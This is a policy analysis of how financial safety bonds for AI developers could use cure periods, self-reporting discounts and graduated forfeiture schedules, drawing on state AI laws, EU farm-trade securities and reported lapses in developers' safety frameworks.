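Texas applies notice and cure directly to AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids, among other things, building AI systems that intentionally encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate. The state's attorney general must notify a violator in writing and wait 60 days before suing. The violator avoids the penalty if, within that time, it cures the violation and sends a written statement that it has done so, supplied documents showing how, and changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

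The penalties depend on whether repair was possible:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable but not cured, or breach of a statement about a cure | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

A bond could copy Texas's distinction between curable and incurable violations, but it would need larger penalties. A developer that gained $2 million a day would make $120 million during the 60-day cure period, and afterwards even the highest daily penalty would take only 2 per cent of its daily gain. Texas leaves a court to decide after a violation whether it was curable, but the parties to a bond can settle most of that when they draft it. Texas's penalty for breaching a statement about a cure is especially weak, since it is no higher than the penalty for failing to cure. A safety bond should treat a false claim of repair as a serious breach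 with no right to cure, because otherwise a developer loses little by lying.

Connecticut's experience suggests that companies' claims to have cured a breach need checking. Its privacy law gave companies 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thought a cure was possible. Six months after the law took effect, the attorney general's office had sent more than a dozen notices. Many companies had acted quickly, but every case had needed further correspondence, and the office found it difficult to say how many had fully cured their violations. Some had fixed only part of the problem.

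By April 2025 the office had sent more than two dozen notices about defective privacy policies alone. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), nearly all the companies had taken steps to comply. The exception was TicketNetwork, a ticket seller whose cure period ended on 8 January 2024. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025) states that the company repeatedly claimed to have fixed its privacy policy when it had not. It settled in July 2025, a year and a half after the deadline. By then Connecticut's right to cure had expired, as California's had.

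An assessor with access to the AI developer's system should test the repair before the adjudicator accepts it. Officials could catch TicketNetwork by reading its website, but they could not check a developer's internal safeguards that way. The developer should pay for the test, because its breach made it necessary.

The bond also needs to define what counts as a full repair. Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples* reproduces guidance in which California's attorney general warned companies that a cure might take more than starting to obey the law. A developer that switches its cyberattack monitor back on has stopped the breach, but people may have got dangerous help while it was off. A full cure would include searching the records for those requests, closing the accounts of anyone who misused the model, and warning likely victims.

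Repairs also have to last. Southern's deliveries improved after the five-day letter and then deteriorated, and a developer could likewise restore a safeguard for the inspection and remove it a month later. A limit on repeated cures would prevent this while rarely penalising careful companies. Suppose the bond allows one cure per commitment in any two calendar years. At the 2 per cent yearly rate of innocent slips used earlier, the chance that a given commitment slips in both years is 0.04 per cent, and the chance that any of the 40 does so is about 1.6 per cent. The chance would be higher if slips had lasting causes, such as an understaffed team, but a company already warned about that ought to have hired more people.

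### If nobody decides by the deadline

In most of these procedures, the violator loses nothing unless someone chooses to act. The federal contracting officer "may" end the contract after 10 days, and a state attorney general may sue.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this. The United Nations lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and any country in the deal could start a "snapback" by notifying the Security Council of significant non-performance. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that the deal's drafters chose this structure so that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions.

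France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. They offered to extend the arrangement if Iran met its obligations to international inspectors, dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three countries said Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer, while its foreign minister said Iran had made "good and doable proposals". On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes, short of the nine it needed (Mishra, 2025). The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* quotes the American representative as saying the sanctions would return on 27 September without further Council action.

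Snapback differed from a cure period because Iran could not keep its sanctions relief just by repairing the breach. It also needed the Council's vote. A safety bond could let the developer avoid forfeiture by repairing the breach but otherwise follow the same pattern, with the bank paying automatically at the end of the cure period unless the adjudicator had certified the repair. The developer would lose money if the adjudicator hadn't decided by then, so it would have a strong interest in providing clear evidence early.

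The Iranian case also shows that automatic consequences depend on an undisputed notice. Russia and China argued that nobody had validly triggered the snapback, and the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that they still rejected the sanctions in June 2026. Governments can act on opposite views of whether sanctions are in force, but a bank has to know whether to pay. The bond should therefore let the developer challenge the notice during the first few days of the cure period and treat it as valid after that. The UN arrangement was due to end in October 2025, so the three European countries had little time left when they acted. To avoid the same problem, the money should remain available after the bond expires for any breach already under notice.

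### Developers that report themselves

Under the any-deviation rule, a developer that reports its own breach loses twice as much on average as one that hides a breach with a 50% chance of discovery. The obvious remedy is to reduce the forfeiture for self-reported breaches, and Kaplow and Shavell (1994) calculate the size of the reduction in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

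In their model, someone who commits a harmful act and stays silent faces a penalty s with probability p. Someone who reports the act pays a smaller sum r and avoids investigation. The offender will report if r is no more than p × s. If the authorities set r equal to p × s, everyone who commits the act reports it, and the incentive to commit it does not change because the expected penalty is the same. For the bond, r would be $500 million. The bond would still deter breaches worth up to $500 million to the developer, who would no longer gain by hiding one.

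When offenders report themselves, the authorities save money because they don't have to investigate them. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known sum instead of facing an uncertain penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model treats the harm as done once the act has occurred. But reporting a safety breach early often has a further benefit, because it lets the developer and the adjudicator stop the danger.

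Setting r requires a good estimate of p, which may vary widely between breaches. Outsiders notice a missing public report at once, but may never learn that a team skipped an internal test. Suppose such a test has a one in ten chance of being discovered. Silence then costs the developer $100 million on average, so it will not report the breach if doing so costs $500 million. Lowering the penalty for a reported breach to $100 million would lead the developer to report it without weakening deterrence, because the expected cost of silence was already $100 million. But if the chance of discovery were actually one half, the same discount would reduce the largest gain the bond could deter from $500 million to $100 million. The discount should therefore be largest for breaches that outsiders are least likely to find.

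The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out a long-running policy of this kind. The agency divides a civil penalty into the economic benefit the company got from the violation and a "gravity" component, which punishes the seriousness of the conduct. A company that discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it and meets seven other conditions pays no gravity component. If the company found the violation by chance rather than through an audit or a compliance system, the gravity component is cut by 75 per cent. Either way, the agency can still collect the economic benefit. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do those that caused serious actual harm or may present an imminent and substantial danger.

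If a developer must repay whatever it gained from a breach, the discount for confessing can be generous without encouraging deliberate breaches. Suppose the developer that gained $60 million by switching off its monitor must repay that sum and forfeit a further $80 million if someone else discovers the breach. Staying silent then costs it $70 million on average, which is more than it gained. If it confesses under the EPA's 75 per cent reduction, it repays the $60 million and forfeits $20 million, which leaves it $20 million worse off than if it had kept its promise. A developer that switched off the monitor by accident and gained nothing would confess, because it would forfeit $20 million by confessing and an average of $40 million by staying silent.

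This works only if the adjudicator can measure the gain. Where the gain is a lead over rivals, the bond would have to use Kaplow and Shavell's discount, which requires estimating the chance of discovery but not the gain.

By October 1999, almost four years after the EPA published the first version of its policy, about 670 organisations had used it to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. In the agency's survey of users, 88 per cent said they would use the policy again. The EPA concluded that the policy was working well, but it was evaluating its own programme, and people who have just had a penalty waived are likely to be satisfied. The number of disclosures also doesn't show whether companies committed fewer violations or disclosed the serious ones.

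One of the EPA's conditions is that the company must have found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required. This condition would suit AI developers badly because they will find many of their breaches through tests and reviews that their safety frameworks require. A bond that included it would deny them leniency for many of the breaches it is meant to encourage them to report. Texas's AI law, in contrast, is too lenient, because it protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including tests that simulate attacks, without requiring the defendant to tell anyone. A bond should reduce the forfeiture only if the developer reports what it found.

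### Which AI commitments a developer can cure

The right length for a cure period depends on how long the repair takes and how soon the public needs the protection. The periods below are suggestions for a bond that covers a developer's current models.

| Commitment | What a late repair achieves | Cure period |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log or disclose redactions | Nearly everything, if the missing information still exists | 30 days |
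| Publish a risk report by a date | Nearly everything, if the report arrives before the decision it should inform | 10 days, or until release if sooner |
| Run named tests before release | Everything before release; afterwards it only reveals whether the risk was real | Until release |
| Keep a safeguard running on a released model | Protects against future misuse only | 3 days, with access restricted meanwhile |
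| Protect model weights from theft | Ends the exposure but cannot recover stolen copies | 10 days, with access to the weights restricted; none after a theft |
| Withhold weights, or delay a training run until protections exist | Little or nothing | None |

For the first two kinds of commitment, letting the developer cure a breach for little or no charge does little damage, provided the developer was not hiding something. For a missing safeguard, the charge still owed after the cure has to reflect what the developer gained by going without it.

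The 30- and 60-day cure periods common in privacy law are too long for most of these promises. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six weeks and leaves a promised safeguard off each one. An assessor notices on day 14, and the adjudicator sends a notice that day. A 30-day cure period would end on day 44, but the developer replaces the model on day 42. If withdrawing the old model counts as a cure, the developer never has to install the safeguard, and it can do the same with the next model. A 10-day period would end on day 24, 18 days before the replacement.

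The bond can also attach the notice to the commitment instead of the model, so that the cure period keeps running when the developer releases a new model. A stronger version would forbid the developer to release a new model until it had cured any breach that could affect that model. This would give a company in a close race more reason to cure the breach quickly than most fines would. The ban should not apply to trivial breaches, because stopping a release over a missing log entry would be as disproportionate as taking the whole bond for it.

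Some repairs take longer than 10 days. A developer that skipped eight weeks of promised testing cannot redo it that quickly, and a short deadline would tempt it to rush the tests. Federal contracting officers can allow more than 10 days when necessary, and an adjudicator could do the same, provided the developer keeps the model out of use until it finishes the tests. If the developer will not withdraw the model, the adjudicator should refuse the extension and take the money after 10 days.

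## Graduated schedules: how much each breach should cost

A bond with a cure period still needs a rule for how much a developer loses when it fails to repair a breach in time or commits one that it cannot repair. If the bond has only a materiality test, the developer loses the whole $1,000 million. A graduated schedule sets in advance what share of the bond each kind of breach forfeits, so an adjudicator can take $10 million from one developer and $600 million from another without inventing either figure.

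The share can depend on the class of duty the developer broke, how long the breach lasted, whether the developer had done the same thing before, and whether it acted deliberately. One formula that covers all four is

s = k × (a + d × t), up to a maximum of 1,

where a is the starting share for that class of duty, d is the share added for each day, t is the number of days the breach lasted, and k is a multiplier that equals 1 for a first accident and more for a repeated or deliberate breach. Suppose a safeguard is missing for 20 days, the starting share is 5 per cent and each day adds 0.5 per cent. The developer loses 15 per cent of the bond, or $150 million. If the bond doubles the charge for a repeat, a developer that did the same thing last year loses $300 million.

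### What a small tier can deter

With an even chance of punishment, a 15 per cent tier deters only breaches worth less than $75 million to the developer. The parties should therefore base each tier on what the developer could gain from the breach. If skipping a test could be worth $100 million, the tier for that test has to exceed 20 per cent, however minor the omission looks.

Each forfeiture also leaves less money to deter the next breach. Once the developer has lost 15 per cent, $850 million remains, and the threat of losing all of it deters breaches that would gain the developer up to $425 million. If each minor breach takes 15 per cent of whatever is left, the penalty also falls as the developer's record gets worse, from $150 million for the first breach to $127.5 million for the second and about $108 million for the third. A schedule should apply its percentages to the original sum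 and require the developer to top up the deposit after each forfeiture.

Even without a top-up, a 15 per cent tier weakens deterrence much less than the any-deviation rule does. The honest developer with 40 commitments averages 0.8 innocent slips a year, which would cost it $120 million. That leaves an average of $880 million to deter a grave breach, which is enough if the developer would gain up to $440 million from the breach, compared with a limit of $223 million under the any-deviation rule.

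An annual bill of $120 million for accidents is still high, but a charge as low as 1 per cent deters very little, like the earlier $10 million charge for every deviation. A single percentage cannot be low enough for accidents and high enough for deliberate breaches, which is the main reason to let the share rise with repetition and intent.

### Stopping just short of a step

Suppose a developer has promised eight weeks of testing before a release and gains $8 million for each day it cuts. Under a stepped schedule, it forfeits 15 per cent of the bond for a cut of up to two weeks, 50 per cent for up to four weeks, and the whole bond for anything longer. Under a daily schedule, it forfeits 1.7 per cent of the bond for each day cut. The table assumes a 50 per cent chance that a breach is punished.

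| Days cut | Gain | Average loss, stepped schedule | Average loss, daily schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 million | $75 million | $8.5 million |
| 14 | $112 million | $75 million | $119 million |
| 15 | $120 million | $250 million | $128 million |
| 28 | $224 million | $250 million | $238 million |
| 56 | $448 million | $500 million | $476 million |

Under the stepped schedule the developer does best by cutting exactly 14 days, which leaves it $37 million ahead. The first day triggers the full forfeiture for that tier and the next 13 add nothing to it, so a developer that cuts at all gains by cutting up to the tier's limit. The daily schedule applies marginal deterrence to each day, so no cut is profitable. For that to hold, the share added each day must exceed the daily gain divided by p × B, which here is 8 / 500, or 1.6 per cent.

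Long cuts are probably easier to detect than short ones, in which case the daily charge could be lower for later days. But no schedule can take more than the whole bond. If each day were worth $10 million, skipping all eight weeks would gain the developer $560 million, and neither schedule would deter the developer.

A step in the penalty does no harm if the parties are happy for the developer to stop just short of it. For example, a report that arrives the day before a release can still inform the decision to release, so a sharp rise in the penalty on release day gives the developer a reason to publish in time.

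### Europe's farm-trade securities

The European Union has used graduated forfeiture for farm-trade securities since 1985. Under many earlier rules, a trader forfeited the whole security for breaching any requirement. *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2220/85* (1985) replaced that approach "in the interests of equity" with three classes of requirement. A primary requirement is basic to the purpose of the rule, such as exporting the goods. A secondary requirement is the time limit for meeting a primary one, and all other requirements are subordinate.

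A trader that breached a primary requirement lost all the security for the quantity concerned, so a trader that processed only 900 of a required 1,000 tonnes would lose a tenth. A trader that breached "one or more" subordinate requirements lost 15 per cent, however many it breached. A safety bond that copied this wording would therefore not deter further minor breaches after the first.

For lateness, the regulation took 15 per cent at once and then a daily share of the remaining 85 per cent. The daily rate was 10 per cent if the time limit was 40 days or less, 5 per cent if it was between 41 and 80 days, and 2 per cent if it was longer. A trader that was one day late on a 40-day limit lost

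15% + (10% × 85%) = 23.5%.

After ten days it had lost everything. Under the same schedule, the safety bond would lose $235 million on the first day and $85 million on each day after that.

The daily rate was higher for short limits, presumably because one day is a larger part of a short period. But the three bands also created jumps in the amount forfeited. Being ten days late cost the whole security under a 40-day limit but only 57.5 per cent of it under a 41-day limit. On a $1,000 million bond, that extra day in the limit would have been worth $425 million to a developer that expected to be ten days late.

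A separate rule covered late proof. A trader that performed its duty but sent the proof late lost the whole security, then got 85 per cent back if it produced the proof within the next 18 months. A safety bond could treat evidence of a completed test in the same way. The developer would have a strong reason to find the missing records, but would still forfeit part of the bond for leaving the adjudicator in doubt.

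A trader could also lose money for more than one breach at once. It lost 23.5 per cent for being one day late and 15 per cent of the remaining 76.5 per cent for breaking a subordinate requirement, or about 35 per cent in total. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2012* (2012), which consolidated the rules after several amendments, kept the three classes but based the deduction for the subordinate requirement on the full sum, so the same trader lost 38.5 per cent.

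The Commission adopted the 1985 regulation on 22 July, two months before the court struck down total forfeiture in *The Queen, Ex Parte E. D. and F. Man (Sugar) Ltd*. The Commission had accepted the general argument for proportion, but the new schedule's partial forfeitures for lateness did not apply to time limits for requesting or using import and export licences. The schedule would therefore not have helped the sugar trader, whose case concerned such a time limit.

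### Simpler rules after 2014

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 907/2014* (2014) replaced the three classes with three practical situations: the trader did not perform, performed late, or sent the proof late. Its preamble describes "complicated calculation methods which were the basis for confusion" under the earlier rules.

For late performance, the European Commission now took 10 per cent at once, then a daily percentage of what was left after that deduction. The daily rate was 5 per cent where goods had to leave the EU's customs territory and 2 per cent where they had to be imported into a country outside the EU. The table compares the old and new forfeitures.

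| Days late | 1985: limit of 40 days or less | 1985: limit of 81 days or more | 2014: leaving EU territory | 2014: import elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 16.7% | 14.5% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 23.5% | 32.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 32% | 55% | 28% |
| 20 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simpler 2014 wording introduced an ambiguity. The 1985 text specified that each day's share came from the sum left after the first 15 per cent. The 2014 text refers only to "the remaining balance", which could mean the sum left after the first 10 per cent or a balance that shrinks every day. At 5 per cent a day, a trader would lose the whole bond after 20 days if the balance is fixed, but about 68 per cent of it if the balance shrinks. The fixed balance seems the more natural reading, but the difference on a $1,000 million bond is $323 million. A worked example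 would have removed the doubt.

The 2014 rule for late proof uses a neater formula. For each day of delay, the trader loses 20 per cent divided by the number of days in the time limit. If it had 40 days to send the proof, each day late costs 0.5 per cent, and if it had 200 days, each costs 0.1 per cent. Either way, taking twice the permitted time costs 20 per cent. The charge rises with the length of the delay relative to the time limit, and there are no bands to exploit. A safety bond could use this formula for reports, although a developer with 30 days to publish would lose nearly $7 million for each day it was late.

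The same regulation also contained a badly stepped scale for traders who were late returning a used or expired export licence. It applied where the authorities had fixed the licence's export subsidy in advance.

| Days after the licence expired | Share forfeited |
|---|---|
| 61 to 90 | 10% |
| 91 to 120 | 50% |
| 121 to 150 | 70% |
| 151 to 180 | 80% |
| More than 180 | 100% |

The forfeiture rose by 40 per cent of the security between day 90 and day 91. A trader that missed day 90 could then wait until day 120 without forfeiting more.

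The rules in force since January 2023 drop this scale but keep the 10 per cent initial deduction, the daily rates of 2 and 5 per cent, and the formula for late proof. A trader that returns any other used or expired licence late loses 15 per cent if it does so within 730 days of expiry, and everything after that. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/57* (2023) corrected a cross-reference in the formula for late proof but did not change the percentages.

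Licence securities also have a small materiality test. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1237* (2016), a trader gets its security back in proportion to the quantity it imported or exported, after an allowance for small shortfalls. A trader that moved less than 5 per cent of the licensed quantity loses the whole security. In the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, the authority returns the whole security if the forfeiture would be £100 or less.

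European traders have been subject to partial forfeiture for four decades, which is good evidence that authorities can administer it but no evidence of whether it deters breaches. The Commission changed the schedule in 2014 because people found it confusing, and did not claim that the old percentages had deterred traders too much or too little.

### Disputes over the class of a duty

When the penalty depends on how a duty is classified, a trader facing forfeiture will dispute the classification. The European Court of Justice's *Kyritzer Starke (Agriculture)* (1998) concerned a German company that received subsidies for processing starch. One of its products, esterified starch, could be turned back into raw material, so a dishonest company could claim the subsidy twice. To prevent this, the rules required manufacturers to prove that they had exported the product or used it to make something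 else.

Kyritzer lodged securities in December 1991 and January 1992 but proved proper use for only part of the starch. In May 1995 the customs office took the security for the rest. The company pointed out that the rules expressly called processing the starch a primary requirement but did not describe its later use that way. Kyritzer argued that if proper use was only a subordinate requirement, the company could still supply the proof.

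The court looked at the duty's purpose instead of its label. Processing was the essential operation, and the proof of proper use ensured that nobody could reverse it, so the duty to provide proof was part of the duty to process. The rules also aimed to prevent fraud. Kyritzer therefore lost the whole security for the starch it could not account for. The judges rejected its complaint that this was disproportionate, because the penalty could deter fraud and the authorities needed a date after which missing proof would count as a breach.

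Under the 1985 schedule, a primary breach of a $1,000 million bond would cost the developer $850 million more than a subordinate breach. A dispute over the class of a breach would therefore involve nearly as much money as a dispute over materiality in a bond without a schedule. More tiers would reduce the amount in dispute. If the tiers were 5, 15, 40 and 100 per cent, a developer arguing that its breach belonged in the second tier instead of the third would be disputing $250 million.

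The bond should also assign every commitment to a class by name. The 1985 schedule did not apply where a regulation did not define its primary requirements. A similar gap in the bond would leave the adjudicator with no penalty to impose, so the bond needs a default class for duties the parties forgot to classify.

Courts have accepted a flat penalty for all breaches in the top class. In the European Court of Justice's *Exportslachterijen van Oordegem BVBA v Belgische Dienst voor Bedrijfsleven en Landbouw* (1994), a Belgian slaughterhouse had sold pigmeat to the state under an emergency scheme against swine fever, and was paid immediately in return for a security worth 110 per cent of the price. Checks showed that the meat was not what the company had sold. Asked by a Belgian court, the European court ruled that the state could keep the whole security, however serious the irregularity was,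 if the trader had breached a principal obligation, meaning one essential to the purpose of the scheme. It gave the origin of the meat as an example, since the scheme existed to remove meat from the affected area.

A safety bond that a developer forfeited in full for knowingly releasing a model without its promised safeguards would be in a similar position. But the ruling does not make a flat top tier wise, because a developer already facing full forfeiture would lose no more of the bond for a worse breach.

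### Starting points that an adjudicator can move

New Jersey's guidelines for returning forfeited bail combine a schedule with judges' discretion. If a defendant fails to appear, the company that guaranteed the bail forfeits it. The company normally gets nothing back while the defendant is missing, but it can ask a judge to return part of the money once the defendant is back in custody. The guidelines give judges a starting point based on how closely the company supervised the defendant, how hard it tried to find them, and whether the defendant committed a new crime while at large. Judges then adjust the amount for other circumstances, such as the length of the absence and the state's expenses.

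Two features would suit a safety bond. The company starts from a total loss and has to justify the return of any money, so it has a reason to produce its records. The amount returned also depends on its conduct before and after the failure. A developer that had checked its safeguards weekly and shut off access within an hour of finding a fault could get back more than one that had done neither.

If the adjudicator has wide discretion, the developer cannot calculate its loss in advance, and the adjudicator may return too much to a company it does not want to hurt. The bond could limit the adjustment. For example, if the schedule sets the forfeiture at 20 per cent, the adjudicator could choose anything from 15 to 25 per cent and would have to publish reasons. On a $1 billion bond, the parties would then dispute at most $100 million.

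### The penalty scales in AI laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three American state laws on the most advanced AI models as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says California's Senate Bill 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

California allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer does not follow its own safety framework. The clause does not require the departure to be material, so in effect any deviation is a violation and its seriousness affects only the size of the penalty. Other parts of the law do refer to materiality. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, and after a material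 change to the framework it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

These penalties are small compared with the gains from a breach. A $1 million penalty is 0.1 per cent of the $1,000 million bond, and with a 50 per cent chance of punishment it deters gains of only up to $500,000. The developer that earned $2 million a day by switching off its cyberattack monitor would earn back the fine in half a day. This could change if a court counted each day or each affected user as a separate violation. The laws may still be useful, because Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. But a developer that complies for financial reasons probably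 does so to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

The EU's AI Act allows much higher fines. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is more than the bond. Unlike a bond of fixed size, the maximum also rises with the company's turnover.

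The same ceiling applies to a provider that supplies false information or withholds information the Commission has requested. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine. For most other companies, the maximum under the Act depends on the breach: 7 per cent of turnover for prohibited uses of AI, 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties and 1 per cent for giving the authorities incorrect information.

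None of these laws contains a graduated schedule in the sense used here. They set maximum penalties and leave the amount to a court or regulator, so a developer cannot look up what a particular breach will cost. A bond could add that certainty, and in the American states it would also account for nearly all of the money a developer stands to lose.

### When a penalty becomes a price

Small forfeitures may encourage the breaches they punish. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for arriving ten or more minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their previous level. They did not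 fall when the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week. Late arrivals did not rise similarly at the four centres without a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty about keeping a teacher waiting once they were paying for the extra time. Or they may have been unsure how a centre would respond to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the response would be mild.

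Both explanations could apply to a bond. A large company may feel little guilt about a breach, but its safety staff care about keeping promises. If a late report costs $1 million under the schedule, a manager can tell them the company has budgeted for it. The second explanation seems more relevant to executives. A developer that has never broken a public commitment cannot be sure how regulators, customers and employees will react. A published schedule could replace executives' vague fear of serious trouble with a modest figure.

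The experiment is weak evidence that penalties of the size considered here would backfire. It covered ten centres in one city and tested only one very small fine, of 10 shekels. Parents might have responded differently to a fine of 200. By contrast, Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that video-rental customers who had just paid a late fee were more likely to return their next rental on time. A large fee had a stronger effect than a small one, though both effects faded quickly. Their study doesn't show how people respond to a new penalty, because the customers had faced late fees from the start.

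Putting a price on a breach would be acceptable for some commitments. If a developer pays $3 million for filing a report three days late, and the delay does the public almost no harm, nobody has much reason to complain. A price is dangerous when it is lower than the harm the breach causes, or when the public does not want the conduct at any price.

Charges that rise with repetition make it harder for a developer to keep paying to break its commitments. Suppose minor breaches cost 1 per cent of the bond for the first in a year, 5 per cent for the second and 15 per cent for each one after that. The honest developer with 40 commitments would lose about $23 million a year on average, compared with $120 million under a flat 15 per cent charge. A deliberate minor breach with an even chance of punishment would cost about $26 million on average, because an accidental breach may already have incurred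 the 1 per cent charge that year. A second deliberate breach in the same year would add about $39 million. Under a flat 1 per cent charge, each deliberate breach would cost $5 million on average.

The schedule can also exclude deliberate breaches from its lowest tiers. Suppose a company forfeits 1 per cent of its bond for an accident and 20 per cent for the same breach committed on purpose, and the adjudicator recognises intent in half of the deliberate breaches it punishes. The average forfeiture for a deliberate breach is 10.5 per cent, which deters gains of up to $52.5 million, compared with $5 million without the higher tier. If the adjudicator also mistook one accident in 20 for a deliberate breach, the average cost of an accident would rise from $10 million to $19.5 million. So even an unreliable judgement about intent adds far more to deterrence than it costs an honest company.

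The bond should state that paying for a breach does not give the developer permission to continue it. A developer charged for a missing safeguard should still have to install it, and the daily charge should continue until it does.

### A schedule for the $1,000 million bond

The following schedule puts these ideas together. The percentages are illustrative, and parties with better estimates of the gains should change them.

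| Breach | Taken at once | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| Missing log entry or undisclosed redaction | 0.1% | None |
| Report late, but in time for the decision it should inform | None | 0.1% |
| Promised testing period cut short | None | 1.7% per day cut |
| Promised safeguard missing from a released model | 5% | 0.5% |
| Report withheld until after the decision, or materially false | 45% | None |
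| Knowing release of a model that failed a named test | 100% | None |

A deliberate breach of any kind would cost at least 20 per cent of the bond. The 45 per cent charge for a withheld report exceeds the $400 million that, on the earlier figures, a developer could save by hiding a serious breach. The charge for a missing safeguard is $5 million a day. With an even chance of punishment, that averages $2.5 million a day, which exceeds a gain of $2 million a day until the bond runs out. That would take 190 days, and an adjudicator should have ended the breach long before then.

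Suppose 25 of the honest developer's 40 commitments concern records, ten concern report deadlines and five concern safeguards. Each has a 2 per cent chance of a slip. A late report is ten days late on average, and a missing safeguard stays missing for 30 days. The expected loss is then

0.02 × (25 × $1 million + 10 × $10 million + 5 × $200 million) = $22.5 million a year.

The five safeguards account for $20 million of this, so the developer would direct its money and attention to where a failure is most dangerous. Under the any-deviation rule, a missing log entry cost as much as a missing safeguard. The bond would still deter a grave breach worth up to about $489 million.

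One event, such as a server failure, may breach several commitments, so the bond needs a rule for combining the charges. When the European Commission applies flat-rate cuts to a member state's farm funding, it uses only the highest rate if a single procedure finds several faults. This rule would be too lenient on a developer that skipped a test in March and hid a report in June, because the second breach might cost it nothing. A bond could instead apply only the highest charge to breaches with the same cause and add together the charges for breaches with different causes.

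The parties could also divide the deposit. Under the 1993 rules in Kyritzer, manufacturers of esterified starch lodged one security for processing it and a separate one, equal to the subsidy, for its proper use. Losing one did not reduce the other. A developer could deposit $800 million for basic duties and $200 million for everything else, so that repeated paperwork breaches would never reduce the money securing its basic duties. But the most it could lose for a basic breach would fall to $800 million, and the largest gain the bond could deter would fall from $500 million to $400 million. Requiring the developer to top up a single deposit avoids that reduction, provided it can find the money quickly. If it cannot, the adjudicator could bar it from releasing new models until it has restored the full sum.

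## How the rules would treat recorded deviations by AI developers

No AI developer is known to have posted a safety bond, but several have missed commitments in their safety frameworks or been accused of doing so. This section assumes that each of these developers had posted a $1 billion bond on the framework it had in force at the time.

### Four rules for the test

Under the any-deviation rule, a developer forfeits the whole bond for any departure from the framework. The materiality test used here treats a deviation as material if the developer made it knowingly, or if a reasonable outside safety researcher who knew about it would have judged the model's risk differently. A developer forfeits the whole bond for a material breach.

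Under the cure rule, the developer has ten days from notice or its own discovery of a breach, whichever comes first, to repair it without charge. If it misses that deadline, it loses the whole bond. It has no right to cure after releasing a model that failed a named test.

The schedule keeps the illustrative percentages suggested earlier, with slightly wider wording to fit real cases.

| Breach | Taken at once | Added per day |
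|---|---|---|
| Missing log entry, undisclosed redaction, or minor departure from a promised test method | 0.1% | None |
| Report or regular evaluation late, but in time for the decision it should inform | None | 0.1% |
| Promised testing before release cut short or skipped | None | 1.7% per day cut |
| Promised safeguard missing from a model in use | 5% | 0.5% |
| Report withheld until after the decision, or materially false | 45% | None |
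| Knowing release of a model that failed a named test | 100% | None |

A deliberate breach costs at least 20 per cent of the bond, and no developer can lose more than the whole bond. If one cause leads to several breaches, only the highest charge applies. A developer that finds an accidental breach itself, fixes it and reports it to the adjudicator within 21 days pays a quarter of the charge.

### Evaluations three days late

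In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted four shortfalls. The policy required evaluations every three months, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, the methods they use to draw out a model's full capabilities. It also called the definition of the interval ambiguous. The next version of the policy clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months.

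The other shortfalls concerned how Anthropic ran the tests. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although on one reading it had to. Some tests did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the safety margin it had promised for a sixfold increase in scale.

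The missing techniques look more serious than the delay. Without them, testers may fail to draw out a model's abilities and conclude that a dangerous model is safe, whereas a good test finished three days late still gives the right answer.

### Three accusations

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes disputes over the frameworks of xAI, OpenAI and Google. The article comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies, so it presents the case against the companies, though it also reports their replies.

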